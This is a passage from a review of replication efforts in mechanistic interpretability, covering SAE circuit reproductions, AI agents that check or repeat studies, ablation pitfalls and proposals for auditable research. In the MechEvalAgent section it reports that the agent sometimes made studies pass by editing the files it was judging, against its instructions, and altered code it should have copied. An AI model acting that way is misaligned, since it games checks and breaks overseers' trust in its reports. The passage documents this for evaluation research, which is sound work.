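The first feature raises the scores of large numbers, much as the original neurons do, but it hardly depends on the starting year. It raises the score of 62 even if the war began in 1790. The second and third look more like entries in a lookup table than a comparison of two numbers, and the fourth often makes the right answer less likely.

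The method worked fairly well for a new team, producing features that were interpretable and relevant to the task, but it only partly reproduced the original mechanism. The choice of prompt may be one reason. A search based on the starting year 1711 will tend to find features tied to the number 11, and Goodfire suspects that other starting years have narrow features of their own. Selecting features over many prompts, as the 2023 study did, might have produced a cleaner circuit.

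The features might also compare numbers only in combination. A feature that always favours years above 60 could be part of a correct mechanism if others lower the scores of years that are too early. The researchers didn't test this by ablating features, and they picked the published examples by hand for being clear or interesting. They also found that some features were active on a much wider range of ordinary text than their effects on the years suggested. Both the tool and the way of selecting components differed from those in the original study, so it's impossible to tell which caused the disagreement.

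### A negative result from five prompts

In an undated post on the forum LessWrong, a contributor who signs as David describes a volunteer project that tried out the SAE circuit method of Marks and colleagues on GPT-2 small. The project scored each feature by its activation multiplied by the slope of the model's prediction error. It then checked whether the highest-scoring feature explained the model's next token:

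| Prompt | Most likely next token | What the top feature promotes |
|---|---|---|
| Copyright (C | ) (82%) | closing parentheses and forms of "be" |
| The biggest name in basketball is Michael | Jordan (81%) | various surnames that follow "Michael" |
| Make America Great | Again (95%) | capitalised transition words |
| To be or not to be, that is the | question (6%) | "question" |
| Good morning starshine, the Earth says | hello (9%) | computer code |

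David counts only the first and fourth as successes. Even in those two cases, the features that fed into the top feature made little sense. Of the three strongest for each prompt, two had no clear meaning and the third promoted casual exclamations.

The basketball prompt is the closest to factual recall, and its result is arguably a partial success. A feature for surnames after "Michael" can't identify Jordan by itself, but in the additive account it wouldn't have to, because other components would supply the connection with basketball. A researcher who looked only at the top feature would miss that combination.

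The project also left out the paired prompts that Marks and colleagues used in their grammar experiments. If it had included a second prompt about a pop star called Michael, the surname feature would have been equally active in both prompts and cancelled out, leaving the features that distinguish basketball from music. The same step might have removed the puzzling features further back, since two of the three were the same for the parenthesis and for "question".

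David concludes that SAEs trained on single layers can't be combined into full explanations and that cross-layer transcoders are probably necessary. Five prompts are weak evidence for that, especially since the project didn't try transcoders on them. The project's standard was also higher than the original study's, since it required an explanation that one could write down almost as a program. The result is a useful warning about applying the method to single prompts, but it doesn't contradict the findings on grammar circuits, which the project didn't repeat.

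### Can AI agents do the checking?

In a test by Bai and colleagues, people took an average of 3.35 hours to assess a published project and its code. Because checking studies this way is slow, they developed MechEvalAgent, which runs on Anthropic's programming assistant Claude Code. The tool runs a study's code, tries to reproduce the results without seeing the original report, and fills in a checklist.

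An AI agent checked 30 studies for reproducibility. Human researchers had written ten of them, and another AI agent had produced the other 20, either by trying to replicate a known finding or by investigating an open question. More than 90% failed at least one check.

That figure counts a project as failing if it failed even one item, so it is not a replication rate. An item counted as failed if the agent rejected it in any of three runs. One item penalised redundant code, which has no bearing on whether a finding is true, and people agreed with the agent's verdict on this item in only 30% to 40% of cases. The human-written projects passed 78.9% of individual items. The ten projects include ROME, the fact-editing method of Meng and colleagues, but Bai and colleagues give no separate result for it.

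The individual failures are more informative than the total:

| What went wrong | Who was responsible | What it means for the original finding |
|---|---|---|
| Code for patching attention heads didn't fit the model | the replicating agent | nothing |
| A circuit for the Mary-and-John task kept −4.2% of the model's performance, but the report claimed strong support | the replicating agent | nothing, unless a careful repeat gets the same number |
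| A correlation of 0.66 became 0.72 on a rerun, because the first run had used only 20 examples without mentioning it | the replicating agent | nothing |
| The code for two tests was missing from a project on removing concepts from models | the original team | others can't rerun those tests, but the results may be right |
| A notebook in a project on how models track beliefs was damaged and wouldn't open | the original team | the same |

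None of these failures shows that a published finding is wrong. If the agent reported only its conclusion, readers could easily mistake the first three for failed replications.

MechEvalAgent found 67 of the 87 failures that human experts had identified, and 51 that they had missed. But in early runs it sometimes made a study pass by editing the files it was supposed to judge, although its instructions forbade this. The researchers have since restricted its access to files. The agent also sometimes altered code that it should have copied exactly.

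### Getting the published answer

An agent that repeats a published study can also agree with it for the wrong reasons. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) gave an agent built on Claude Opus 4.1 the components of six published circuits, none of them for factual recall, and asked it to work out what each component does. The agent could design its own experiments. GPT-5 then compared the agent's explanations with the published ones. They agreed fairly well, but the researchers found several reasons not to trust the agreement.

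The published explanation may be doubtful. An earlier study described one head in Pythia-160M as attending to the previous token. On 150 ordinary texts, the head attended most to the previous token only 42% of the time. An agent graded against the published label would lose marks for rejecting it, even though that may be the better answer.

The agent may also have memorized the published findings. When the researchers asked Claude about the Mary-and-John circuit without letting it run any experiments, it listed the heads by number and described their roles. For another task, remembering what is in each of several boxes, it guessed an algorithm close to the published one. A simpler system that received a fixed set of results and could not run its own experiments scored about as well as the agent.

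To see whether Claude used the evidence at all, Haklay and colleagues mixed the experimental results for the Mary-and-John task with shuffled ones:

*noisy result = (1 − α) × real result + α × shuffled result*

Claude's score fell substantially once α exceeded 0.7, so the evidence did matter. If Claude had relied on memory alone, the score should have stayed about the same even at α = 1. The score changed little below 0.7, which could mean that Claude was relying on memory there or that it could still see the real pattern. A head that puts 90% of its attention on one name would still put more than a quarter there at α = 0.7, and the pattern would be visible if this recurred across many prompts while the shuffled peaks moved around.

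The researchers propose a test that doesn't need a published answer to compare against. If two heads do the same job, swapping their weights should hardly change the model's output. They used this to score how well different groupings of heads fit the model, on a scale from −1 to 1. The published groupings, which were made by humans, scored between 0.02 and 0.21, and random groupings scored between −0.28 and −0.18. The published groupings are clearly better than chance, but they don't divide the heads into sharply distinct groups.

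Wang, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanist*, had agents design replications. They gave their system, also called Mechanist, and two competitors one claim from each of 16 recent papers, but not the paper or its code. Three human experts rated Mechanist's experiments between 83% and 92% on four criteria, such as data use and experimental design. Claude Code scored about 9 to 13 percentage points lower than Mechanist, and AI Scientist, an earlier research agent, scored 31 to 38 points lower than Mechanist.

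These scores measure how well the agents carried out the experiments, not how many of the 16 claims held up. An agent could score well on analysing results even if its finding differed from the original, as long as it explained the difference plausibly. AI Scientist scored low mainly because missing software, unusual data layouts and wrong file paths used up its limited attempts. Claude Code had fewer such problems, but in one experiment it used a different steering method from the one required, so a failure there would have been weak evidence against the claim. Withholding the paper also doesn't remove anything the underlying model learned about it in training, which is the problem Haklay and colleagues describe.

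### No overall replication rate

Of the three replication attempts described here, one succeeded, one partly succeeded and one failed. These results can't be used to estimate a replication rate for interpretability research as a whole, because the researchers chose what to repeat and may not have published every attempt. Large projects in psychology and cancer biology have estimated replication rates by repeating a set of published experiments.

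### Why repeats go wrong

Some failures have well-documented causes, including the missing test code, the damaged notebook, and incompatible software. Software incompatibility stopped code from running in both agent-made and human-written projects.

Code that runs but does the wrong thing is more dangerous than code that fails to run. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) compares a naive and a correct way of ablating heads in DistilGPT2, a compressed version of GPT-2 with 72 heads. The correlation between the heads' importance under the two methods was 0.001, whereas methods that removed the same thing should agree on which heads matter. The naive method presumably acts after the model has mixed the outputs of all the heads in a layer, so it removes a little of every head's output instead of all of one head's. Two teams could therefore both report that they had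 ablated "head 8" and get unrelated results.

Some studies also used too few prompts or chose results for their clarity, which is known mostly because the researchers disclosed it. Goodfire selected its features from one prompt and then picked examples by hand. Lindsey and colleagues took their published graphs from the minority of prompts that worked well. A second team that picked its prompts at random should expect less tidy results than the published ones, even if every published example is correct. Reporting errors can also make a study harder to repeat. For example, Yu and colleagues number the head for stated capitals inconsistently.

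Other causes are plausible, but these studies don't demonstrate them. A team might try several metrics and thresholds but publish only the most impressive result, in which case a repeat will usually find a weaker effect. The closest case is the agent that used only 20 examples without reporting it, but the rerun on the full data gave a higher number, so the omission hadn't made the result look better. A software update might also change a result without causing an error. The recorded software problems mostly caused visible failures, which are much easier to notice.

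Better records would help with both kinds. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* gives the exact versions of its software and models, every random seed, the effect of every head, and the scores for individual examples. A second team that gets a different result could use these to find where the two runs diverge. A study that uses SAE features would also have to publish the trained SAE, because another training run might not produce the same features.

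The paper also shows how to report a repeat that only partly succeeds. Its tests on DistilGPT2 confirmed the earlier GPT-2 findings about ablation methods and random controls, but DistilGPT2 got only 90% of the copying examples right, so GPT-2's near-perfect accuracy did not carry over. It got none of the 200 arithmetic examples right. An ablation can't lower an accuracy of zero, so an unchanged score there wouldn't show that a head is irrelevant.

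### When published accounts conflict

Two studies can also disagree when neither is a repeat of the other. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) describes a case involving small networks trained on group operations, a kind of abstract arithmetic. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda gave one account of the mechanism in 2023, and Stander and co-authors gave a contradictory one in 2024. Both papers passed peer review. In 2025, Wu and co-authors found that each account was partly right, but that the two could not be compared directly because their methods differed.

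Lan and colleagues argue that readers who need a dependable answer, for example in medicine, can't wait for a third paper to settle each dispute. They propose a system with three parts:

- **Continuous review.** Researchers would post replications, failed attempts and partial results on a shared platform, where others could comment on them or continue the work.
- **Shared guidelines.** The community would turn recurring lessons into minimum standards. One might require tests on random samples of the data and a report of the cases that failed. Another might require checking whether an SAE feature stays inactive on examples it should cover.
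- **Tracing of evidence.** Each claim would link to the experiments and assumptions behind it. If one of these turned out to be wrong, the system would flag every claim that depended on it. AI agents could do some of the tracing, with people checking their work.

The third part would be especially useful for factual recall. Several later studies built on causal tracing with noise, so doubts about the noise should lead researchers to re-examine those studies. Readers currently have to find that connection themselves.

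The main obstacle is motivation, since, as Lan and colleagues acknowledge, checking small parts of other people's papers takes time and brings little prestige. They hope that public portfolios of reviews and credit for partial contributions will change this, and they point to the lively discussions on LessWrong as a sign that people are willing. But a portfolio will only help someone's career if employers and universities value it, and the platform has no users yet.

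They also respond to the objection that standards could stifle a young field. Their guidelines would be minimal and open to revision, and meeting them wouldn't certify that a study is right. That caution is sensible, because a checklist can establish that a team ran a random control but not that the control was fair. Better reviewing would not have been enough for the dispute about group operations either, which needed a third study.
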